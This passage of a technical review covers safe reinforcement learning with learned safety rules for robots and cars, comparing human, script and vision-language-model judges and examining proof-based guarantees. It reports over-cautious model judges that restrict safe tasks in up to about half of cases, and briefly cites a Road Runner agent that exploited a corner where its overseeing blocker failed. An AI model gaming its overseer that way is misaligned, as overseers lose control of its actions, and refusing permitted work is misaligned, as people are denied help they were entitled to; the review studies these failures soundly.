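| Pick up an object | 92.8% / 0.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 |
| Find and pick up | 63.7% / 8.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's cost was 83.6% lower than FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often. On tasks designed to be impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, while FLaRe kept colliding with things and had a cost of 71.7.

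But the robot still committed about eight violations per run on the hardest task, and Hu and colleagues criticise average limits for this weakness. The percentages for AEGIS and SafeVLA do not show which is safer, because the two systems have no common test. AEGIS counts runs in which an arm disturbs one obstacle, while SafeVLA counts all violations by a robot that moves around a home.

Trained rules are hard to change. A new rule would need new code for detecting violations as well as more training, and the original training took 15 to 25 million steps on eight high-end graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA on five rules it had not been trained on, which GPT-4 had suggested after analysing unsafe behaviour. Its total safety cost was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, the original rules already covered at least 95% of the violations of each new one, so the test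 provides little evidence of how SafeVLA would handle a rule such as "stay off this rug".

*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses the mathematics of filters in training. It learns a reachability estimate from camera images, using safety scores from a vision-language model, and trains the policy to pursue the task in safe states and to recover when it is near unsafe ones. Across five benchmarks, it cut the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

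Training and filtering can also be combined. Agarwal notes that a filter acts only on the commanded motion, so it can protect a policy that has already had safety training. A robot could then learn lasting rules in training, such as not touching a hot stove, and get temporary ones from the people around it, such as not crossing today's caution tape.

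## Whether scripts and language models can replace human judges

Designers need a judge of what counts as dangerous, whether they train a limit into a policy or enforce it with a filter. The argument for using a program is that people can't supply enough feedback. One person working full-time would need about two months to answer the queries of PbCRL, the comparison-based method, and more than a year to train a blocker for a fairly safe Atari agent. A program can label every step of every run, and its standard doesn't drift over a month of work.

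The argument for human judges is that people define what the agent should learn. Chirra and colleagues note that judgements about safe driving are often subjective and can vary from person to person. If "too close" means closer than other road users will accept, a program's label is correct only when those road users would agree with it, and checking that requires asking them.

### Who supplied the feedback

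In most of the main experiments on learned costs, nobody was asked.

| Method | Feedback in the main experiments | Feedback from people |
|---|---|---|
| RLSF (labels) | Script that reads the true cost | None |
| TraCeS (labels) | Script that reads the true cost | One annotator, one task, 100 runs |
| PbCRL (comparisons) | Script, assumed free of errors | Existing comparisons of language-model responses |
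| PreSa (comparisons and labels) | Script, 10,000 pairs per task | Two driving tasks, which people also scored |
| HACO (takeovers) | One person per experiment | All of it |

Scripts are useful because they give the same answer every time, so researchers can change one part of an algorithm and attribute any difference in the results to that change. But experiments with scripts test only whether an algorithm can recover a known rule, not whether people can give equally consistent labels.

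Chirra and colleagues assume that a true cost function lies behind the evaluator's answers. A script automatically meets this assumption because it computes its answers from a cost function. A person who calls the same overtake safe one day and unsafe another does not meet it, because no cost function can fit both answers. HACO used a real person, but only one per experiment, so its results can't show how much depends on the choice of person.

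### Random mistakes and human ones

Researchers usually simulate human error by flipping some of a script's answers at random. With enough wrong answers, PbCRL's cost model lost its advantage and a drone trained with PreSa went over its limit.

Random flips are a fairly mild test, at least for a method like RLSF, which forbids a state if fewer than half of its labels are "safe". Suppose a share f of a state's labels would be "safe" if nobody made mistakes, and the evaluator gets each label wrong with probability q. The share then becomes

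f(1 − q) + (1 − f)q.

For any q below a half, this is above a half exactly when f is. With q = 0.1, a dangerous state that should never get a "safe" label gets one 10% of the time, and RLSF still forbids it. The errors slow learning, but with enough labels they don't change the result.

People's mistakes tend to follow patterns, and collecting more labels doesn't remove those patterns. Suppose a robot takes ten steps a second and brushes against a vase for three steps, while an annotator watching live always presses the button half a second late. She will label all three steps of contact as safe and some harmless later steps as unsafe. RLSF reduces this problem by collecting labels from recordings, after the evaluator has seen the whole run. Drivers take over live, so the method for learning from deployed cars in Chinese cities shifted their corrections earlier in time.

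### Annotators who want different things

Annotators can also disagree because they have different aims. One may prefer a fast drive and another a smooth one, even if neither wants a crash. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* tries to recover what such people have in common from comparisons that cover overall behaviour, not just safety.

The paper assumes that each person's reward for a step is the sum of a personal part and a shared part. The shared part is −K if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If a run has L steps and each step's personal reward is between −M and M, two runs can differ by at most 2LM in total personal reward. If K is greater than 2LM (200 for 100 steps and M = 1), everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. A single reward model trained on enough of these comparisons will then score every safe run above every unsafe one.

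A designer who adds this learned reward to the reward for a new task has to choose a weight for it, and the results are very sensitive to that choice. The learned reward also reflects the personal preferences of whoever supplied the most data. In one test, the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others and wanted a robot to stay still, while the others wanted it to move fast. The learned reward correctly favoured safe behaviour, but it also favoured staying still, which is unhelpful if the new task is to run.

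The proposed method combines behaviours instead of rewards:

1. A network reads a batch of comparisons from one person and summarises that person's aims as a short list of numbers, called a code.
2. A policy learns to behave as a person with a given code would like. Each code therefore corresponds to a skill.
3. For a new task, the skills stay fixed. A second policy chooses a code at every step and learns only from the new task's reward, with a penalty for codes unlike those that the comparisons produced.

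If everyone in the crowd avoids the same dangers, every skill should avoid them, and so should any combination of skills. The method requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but not of what anyone's aims are.

The experiments covered six simulated robot tasks. The table gives average results. Reward is scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the oracle scores 1, and cost is shown as a fraction of what an agent incurs when it ignores safety.

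| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Learned reward added with equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, trained through a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Combined skills, trained directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Learned reward from comparisons of safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Combining skills removed nearly all of the cost and kept most of the reward. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the method's average scores changed by less than 0.02, while the added reward's average scores worsened by at least 0.1. The last row suggests, as PreSa's driving results did, that asking people about safety separately works even better where possible. The crowd method is mainly useful for data already collected without a separate question about safety.

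Flipping labels at random made the agents less safe but hardly affected their reward, so a designer who monitored only task performance would not notice the problem.

A formula with the shared penalty built in generated all the comparisons in these experiments, so the results can't show whether real crowds share one. Suppose half the crowd considers a one-second gap between cars dangerous and the other half doesn't. Some skills would then include driving with one-second gaps, and the second policy could learn to choose them in a new task that rewards speed. The agent could end up taking as much risk as the least cautious people in the crowd accept.

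### Naming a hazard

Replacing annotators with a model would avoid these disagreements, but only by adopting the model's standard. Researchers can measure how close that standard is to people's. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. It is a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. They generated the situations from hospital injury reports, science fiction, and photographs of homes and offices to which an image model had added hazards. People then voted on the answers for part of the set.

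Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels in 83.6% of cases overall. On the injury questions, Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo each agreed with the labels in about 90% of cases, and adding a list of safety rules to the prompt raised Gemini's agreement to 94.7%. The model made some odd mistakes, such as objecting to cutting a banana during a live demonstration because one of its rules protected fragile items.

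A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, tests several kinds of judgement separately. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that five people answered each item. Given a written scenario, the best models of the time chose the most likely injury from four options with an average accuracy of 92.3%. The top score was only 74% for judging whether an action would make an injury more or less likely. The models were also less accurate at recognising risks when they watched videos instead of reading text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

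The researchers also asked for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human average in 56% of the videos. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in that time.

Jindal and colleagues discarded written scenarios on which the raters had low consensus, and videos for which the raters' chosen moments had a standard deviation of one second or more. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but it means the agreement rates don't cover borderline cases, where a designer most needs to know whether a model can replace a human judge.

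Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do about a danger. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,632 robot tasks shown in generated images. The model must choose to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In tasks that show a sequence of images, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. For full credit, it must also identify the risk and propose a workable next step. Each table cell gives the result for single images and then for sequences.

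| Model | Right choice | Full credit | Restricted a safe task | Proceeded when it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% / 72.4% | 56.1% / 61.5% | 49.2% / 42.1% | 4.6% / 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% / 72.6% | 55.8% / 57.2% | 41.7% / 26.3% | 6.5% / 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% / 73.0% | 48.5% / 60.9% | 52.7% / 36.8% | 5.7% / 1.8% |

Three experts who had not seen the reference answers relabelled 320 of the examples. Their majority choice matched the reference in 94.0% of single images and 91.7% of sequences, about 20 percentage points above the best models. This comparison slightly favours the experts, since a majority of three is usually more reliable than one person. Also, a language model drafted the reference answers before other experts checked them.

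Most of the models' mistakes are overly cautious. Some, such as asking an unnecessary question, would do little harm. But a judge that often labels safe behaviour as unsafe would bias a learned cost function in the same way that long segments do in RLSF, and the robot would avoid places where it could have worked safely.

Language models are much better judges when a person has already decided the right answer. Cui and colleagues used GPT-5 to check other models' explanations and proposed actions against reference answers. Its judgments matched the human consensus on 93.7% of the single-image responses in a test sample, while two human experts agreed with each other on 99%.

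### Judging how close is too close

A learned cost function for a moving robot has to distinguish a robot passing a person at a comfortable distance from one about to hit her, so naming the hazard is not enough. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested this in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, using three moments from each of several hundred simulated encounters. In one task, the model had to classify the robot as safe, touching an object or touching a person. In the other, it had to predict whether either kind of contact was about to happen, usually within a second.

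The table gives results with cameras on the robot, on the person and in the room. The first two columns show macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and weights all three answers equally. The last column shows how often the judge predicted a collision when the robot and person were close but did not touch.

| Judge | Current contact | Early warning | False alarms in near misses |
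|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2% |

A cost learned from GPT-5.5's warnings would treat most close encounters as collisions, so the robot would learn to stay away from people altogether. A newer model won't necessarily close the gap. In the EmbodiSafety table, GPT-6 Astra is only somewhat better than GPT-5.5 on single images and gets full credit less often on sequences.

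Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot among walking people. When it had to tell safe moments from those in which the robot was within a metre of someone, it was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Its answers followed from its own estimates of distance and movement in 49 of 50 clips, but the distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (r = 0.24). In the simulated tests, giving models depth images did not reliably help.

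Small models that could run on a robot's own computer do worse. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) hand-labeled 1,243 images from a robot's camera with four levels of danger, based on how close people were. Three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters scored near chance, and training on 200 more images barely helped. One version of Qwen caught 79% of the most dangerous scenes but raised many false alarms. The models marked the person who created the danger no more accurately in scenes they had classified correctly than in those they had misclassified.

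Some tests of such models compare their answers with a rule rather than with people's judgments. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) uses the robots' sensor data to label 34,912 frames. Qwen classified the frames best, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several set-ups. Neither result shows whether a pedestrian would have felt endangered.

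In the collision test, the human expert got about a quarter of the answers wrong even with every camera, judged against the simulator's record of contacts. If the rule is simply "don't touch anything", a contact or distance sensor is a better judge than a person or a language model. But a sensor can't determine what distance people consider acceptable. On present evidence, it is sensible to have a model suggest which objects are hazardous, sensors measure how far away they are, and people decide how much room is enough.

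### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these benchmarks trains an agent on a model's judgements and then asks people whether it behaves safely. A direct test would keep everything fixed except the judge:

1. Choose a task with no agreed formula, such as overtaking in a driving simulator, and record a set of runs.
2. Have a group of people, a script with an engineer's best formula, and a vision-language model label the same runs.
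3. Learn a cost function from each set of labels, and train a policy on each with the same algorithm.
4. Ask a different group of people, who don't know which policy is driving, to mark unsafe behaviour and needless hesitation.

The second group has to be different because the first policy may have learned its own annotators' quirks. A fourth policy should learn from as many runs as the model can label, since the argument for automation is that having more labels makes up for their being less accurate. That could work if the model's mistakes are random, but not if it consistently gets distances wrong.

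PreSa's driving tests came closest to answering this question, but all the policies they compared learned from human feedback, so they couldn't show whether a script or language model would have done as well as the human judges.

The study was also too small, at 30 drives per method, to reliably detect a difference between 87% and 80% safe drives. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 440 drives per method, or 1,760 for all four. At 30 seconds a drive, one person could judge them all in just under 15 hours, far less time than it would take to label the training data for most of these methods.

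## What can be guaranteed when the safety rule is learned

Even a study with hundreds of judged drives can only estimate how often a policy behaves safely. Some researchers instead try to prove that a method will keep an agent safe even though the agent's safety rule is learned. They try to prove one of four guarantees: the agent commits no violations while it learns, its average cost stays under a limit, the trained policy has passed a test that unsafe policies rarely pass, or the algorithm only approaches the best permitted policy if it runs for long enough. Each guarantee depends on assumptions about people or the environment, and some of these are much easier to check than others.

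### No violations during training

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the strongest guarantee. Its algorithm, SABRE, never takes an unsafe action in training, and this holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The designer supplies a set of candidate safety rules and one policy known to be safe, such as staying still. Between runs, the agent asks a person about actions on which the remaining candidate rules disagree, and it drops the rules that the answers contradict. Apart from following the known safe policy, it takes only actions that are safe under every remaining rule.

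Suppose a cleaning robot has to learn how close it can get to a staircase. Under every candidate rule, driving forward is safe beyond some distance from the stairs, but the distance differs between rules. The robot already knows that it can drive forward from 80 centimetres away, so it moves to 60 centimetres, stops and later asks whether it could safely drive forward from there. The owner says yes. On the next run, the robot moves to 40 centimetres and asks again, and this time the owner says no. The robot now knows that the limit is between 40 and 60 centimetres, and it learned this without making a dangerous move because it can ask about an action without taking it.

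SABRE rewards the agent for reaching states where the rules disagree, which keeps the number of questions low. Reducing the allowed gap between the final policy's return and the best safe policy's from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the bound on the number of runs at least a hundredfold, but the bound on questions only about threefold. In a small test with five-step runs, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 runs, and its questions covered roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

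The certainty disappears if the true rule is not among the candidates or if an answer is wrong. For example, a loose rug 70 centimetres from the stairs might make driving forward there dangerous, but no rule based only on distance from the stairs can express this. Bennett and colleagues say that relying on a correct set of rules and a known safe policy is a major limitation.

A known safe policy may not exist for every state. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, point out that even a Formula One driver has no safe action left at 100 km/h, one metre from a brick wall. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, therefore checks that safe actions will remain available until the end of the run. It makes three assumptions:

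- The probability that an action is safe depends on a weighted sum of known features.
- Similar states and actions have similar features.
- The designer can supply a conservative policy that changes the state only slowly, such as driving at a low constant speed.

LoBiSaRL uses these assumptions to calculate how far the safety score could fall by the end of the run, and acts only if the score would still be high enough after that fall. The possible fall grows as the agent departs further from the conservative policy.

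This guarantee holds only with high probability, and the risk accumulates over a run. A 95% chance of 50 safe steps requires each step to be safe with a probability of about 99.9%. (The theorem as printed uses the probability of an unsafe step where it needs that of a safe one.)

On 100 random grids, LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% as much reward as an agent that ignored safety. A method that checked only the next step earned 86% but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. However, the hidden safety rule came from the kind of formula that LoBiSaRL assumes, so the test does not show what happens when that formula is wrong.

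### Violations that a supervisor lets through

The training bound for HACO, the method that learns to drive from takeovers, does not assume that the safety rule has any particular form. Li and colleagues limit the number of failures by the supervisor's own error rates:

V ≤ [ε + κ + γεK′ / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

V is the expected number of failures, with later ones discounted by γ per step. The chance that the person's own action is unsafe is at most ε per step, and κ limits how often she lets an unsafe action through. K′ measures how wide a range of actions she permits. (The published theorem has ε² in the last term, but the preceding line of the proof gives ε.)

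Correcting the slip raises the bound from 0.21 failures to 10.1 when ε and κ are both 0.1%, K′ is 1 and γ is 0.99. HACO's actual rate of about 30 violations in 30,000 steps corresponds to a V of 0.1. The corrected bound is about a hundred times higher, which makes it too loose to predict the actual rate.

The proof also measures κ as the share of possible actions that are both dangerous and overlooked, regardless of how often the agent chooses them. But training can make a policy concentrate on the behaviour its overseer misjudges, as the Road Runner agent did when it found a corner where its blocker failed. The bound is valid only if κ describes the actions the agent takes, and these change as it learns.

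### Testing RLSF's limit on average cost

Chirra and colleagues prove that meeting the limit on RLSF's learned cost also means meeting it on the true cost, as long as no segment labelled safe contains a dangerous state.

Suppose an evaluator labels single steps and overlooks a cable on the floor in 60% of viewings. About 60% of the labels for driving over the cable will then be "safe", which is above RLSF's cut-off of a half, so RLSF learns a cost of zero. More labels make this error more likely. If the viewings are independent, the chance that RLSF learns to treat the cable as safe is 68% after 5 viewings, 85% after 25 and 98% after 101.

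The proof then no longer applies. Suppose the threshold is 40 and a policy spends 35 steps per run in recognised hazards and another 50 on the cable. Its learned cost is 35, so it passes, but its true cost is 85.

Smaller errors need not change the result, as the earlier example with a 10% error rate showed. But the evaluator does need to catch each kind of danger more than half the time, and high overall accuracy does not ensure this. If the cable appears in 1% of the steps she labels, missing it 60% of the time lowers her accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

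Longer segments help if the misses are lapses of attention. If the robot spends three steps on the cable and she has an independent 40% chance of noticing it at each step, she will miss it only 22% of the time. But longer segments don't help if she doesn't know that the cable is dangerous.

Tests with random errors in up to 20% of labels do not address this problem, because most labels for every danger remain correct, whereas most of the cable's labels are wrong. In such tests by Low and colleagues, TraCeS mostly kept its costs near or below the limit. On one task, the average cost was 16.3 without errors and 17.2 with 20% errors, though the reported variability rose from 4.7 to 18.9.

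The proof also excludes states the evaluator never sees, because their share of "safe" labels would be zero divided by zero. The neural network still produces an output for these states, but only by extrapolating from states the evaluator did see.

RLSF's novelty sampling can miss unfamiliar behaviour. A run with one new and dangerous moment may contain too few novel states to be sampled. The sampling can also miss a new state because its codes record only signs, so doubling every number in a state leaves its code unchanged.

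Novelty sampling tracks states, not actions. If a robot has often stopped at the top of a staircase, novelty sampling treats that state as familiar, even if the evaluator has never seen the robot drive forward from there. SABRE would query that action if its candidate rules classified it differently. Chirra and colleagues tried tracking actions as well as states, but performance got worse.

### A statistical test before release

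Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, test the finished policy. Their method, HC-RLHF, adapts Safe RLHF for language models:

1. Set aside some prompts for a final test.
2. Train the model on the other prompts under a pessimistic limit. The average learned cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the threshold.
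3. Score the model's responses to the reserved prompts with the learned cost model.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and return the model only if the bound is within the threshold. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

For a threshold of zero, the bound in the fourth step is

U = m + ts / √n,

where m is the average cost of n responses, s is their standard deviation and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The designer chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of returning an unsafe model, and this determines t. Suppose m is −0.5, s is 3 and δ is 10%. With 100 responses, U is −0.11 and the model passes. With 25 responses, U is 0.29 and the model fails, although its average cost is the same. The pessimistic limit in training only makes a pass more likely, and the guarantee comes from the test.

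In 30 trials with δ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would have been only 4%. In a separate comparison with one trial at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF failed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, with the rest tied.

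The main weakness is that the test measures safety with the learned cost model. HC-RLHF trains this model on comparisons alone, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful from harmless responses. Its cost scale therefore has no fixed zero, and an average cost below zero does not mean people would consider the responses safe.

The guarantee also covers only the average response, and only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states the same limits for its own guarantee, which does not apply to individual prompts or responses, or when the kinds of prompts change.

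*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) bases its test on safety labels instead of a learned cost. It uses comparisons to train a score that selects recorded trajectories for a policy to imitate, and uses about 200 separately labelled trajectories to determine whether to certify the result. Flipping some of the comparisons makes the score worse but does not invalidate the certificate, although errors in the labels used for certification could.

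However, the method often fails to certify a result. In one experiment, it certified only 11% of training runs. A simpler method that learned from labels alone certified 9%, or 24% with twice the budget, so adding comparisons to the labels helped little in that experiment.

### Convergence from preference feedback

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves convergence for a method that uses human feedback without training a reward or cost model. This means that the method approaches a solution as it runs for longer.

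In each round, M people compare a run that begins with a particular action to an ordinary run from the same state. If 73% of them consider the first run safer, the Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a safety difference of 1. The same people also judge which run is more helpful and whether ordinary runs are acceptable. The algorithm updates the policy using the comparisons and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using the judgements of acceptability.

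Averaged over T rounds, the loss of reward and the violation of the safety limit are each at most a constant times

1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γᴴ / (1 − γ),

where H is the length of each run and L depends on the formula that links safety to people's answers. Four times as many rounds halve the first term. Increasing M from 16 to 256 reduces the second to about a third. The third comes from cutting off runs that would otherwise continue forever, and it shrinks quickly as H grows.

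The proof assumes that the designer knows the linking formula and that some policy meets the limit with some margin. It allows violations in early rounds and does not guarantee that the final policy is safe. The average over training can meet a limit that the final policy breaks, as in the earlier example of fast and slow driving.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers in an environment with 10 states and 4 actions. With 64 evaluators and one run per comparison, a single round would take 5,184 answers. They also propose a version that compares the current policy with a slightly altered one, so the number of questions no longer depends on the number of states and actions. But the first term in this version's bound shrinks so slowly that halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

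### What a designer can check before deployment

SABRE's strong guarantee assumes that the set of candidate rules includes the correct one. If no candidate fits all the answers, the designer knows that the set is wrong, but data can never confirm that it is right. In the staircase example, SABRE would never ask about the rug, because all the remaining rules classify driving forward at 70 centimetres as safe. A designer could add random questions about actions that the rules classify as safe, but these may miss rare exceptions. The proof for the AEGIS filter had a similar weakness, since it assumed correct perception and the robot arm still had collisions.

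A designer can easily check RLSF's requirement for dangers she already knows about. For example, she can mix recordings of a cable among ordinary ones and see whether the evaluator notices. An evaluator who missed at least half of such cases would have at most a 3% chance of catching all five in a test of five. This check can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, because nobody can prepare recordings of them.

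Researchers can also check the Bradley-Terry formula. If 73% of people consider run A safer than run B, and 73% consider B safer than C, then 88% should consider A safer than C. Estimating each percentage to within five points takes about 300 answers. A result close to 88% would support the formula for those runs, though not for every other kind of danger.

The most direct check is to have people label fresh runs of the finished policy. If they find no unacceptable runs, 29 runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs are acceptable. The same conclusion for 99% takes 299 runs, and for 99.9% it takes 2,995. At 30 seconds per run, viewing them takes about 15 minutes, two and a half hours and 25 hours, respectively. This test does not depend on how the policy learned its safety rule, but it requires accurate labels and test conditions that match deployment.

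For a policy that can train in a simulator, such a test offers more usable assurance than a proof about the learned cost. The test comes too late for a car or robot that could injure someone while still learning, so the designer also needs a supervisor or a reliable safe fallback during training. The designer can first estimate a supervisor's error rates in a simulator, but must then assume that the supervisor will be equally alert in the real vehicle.
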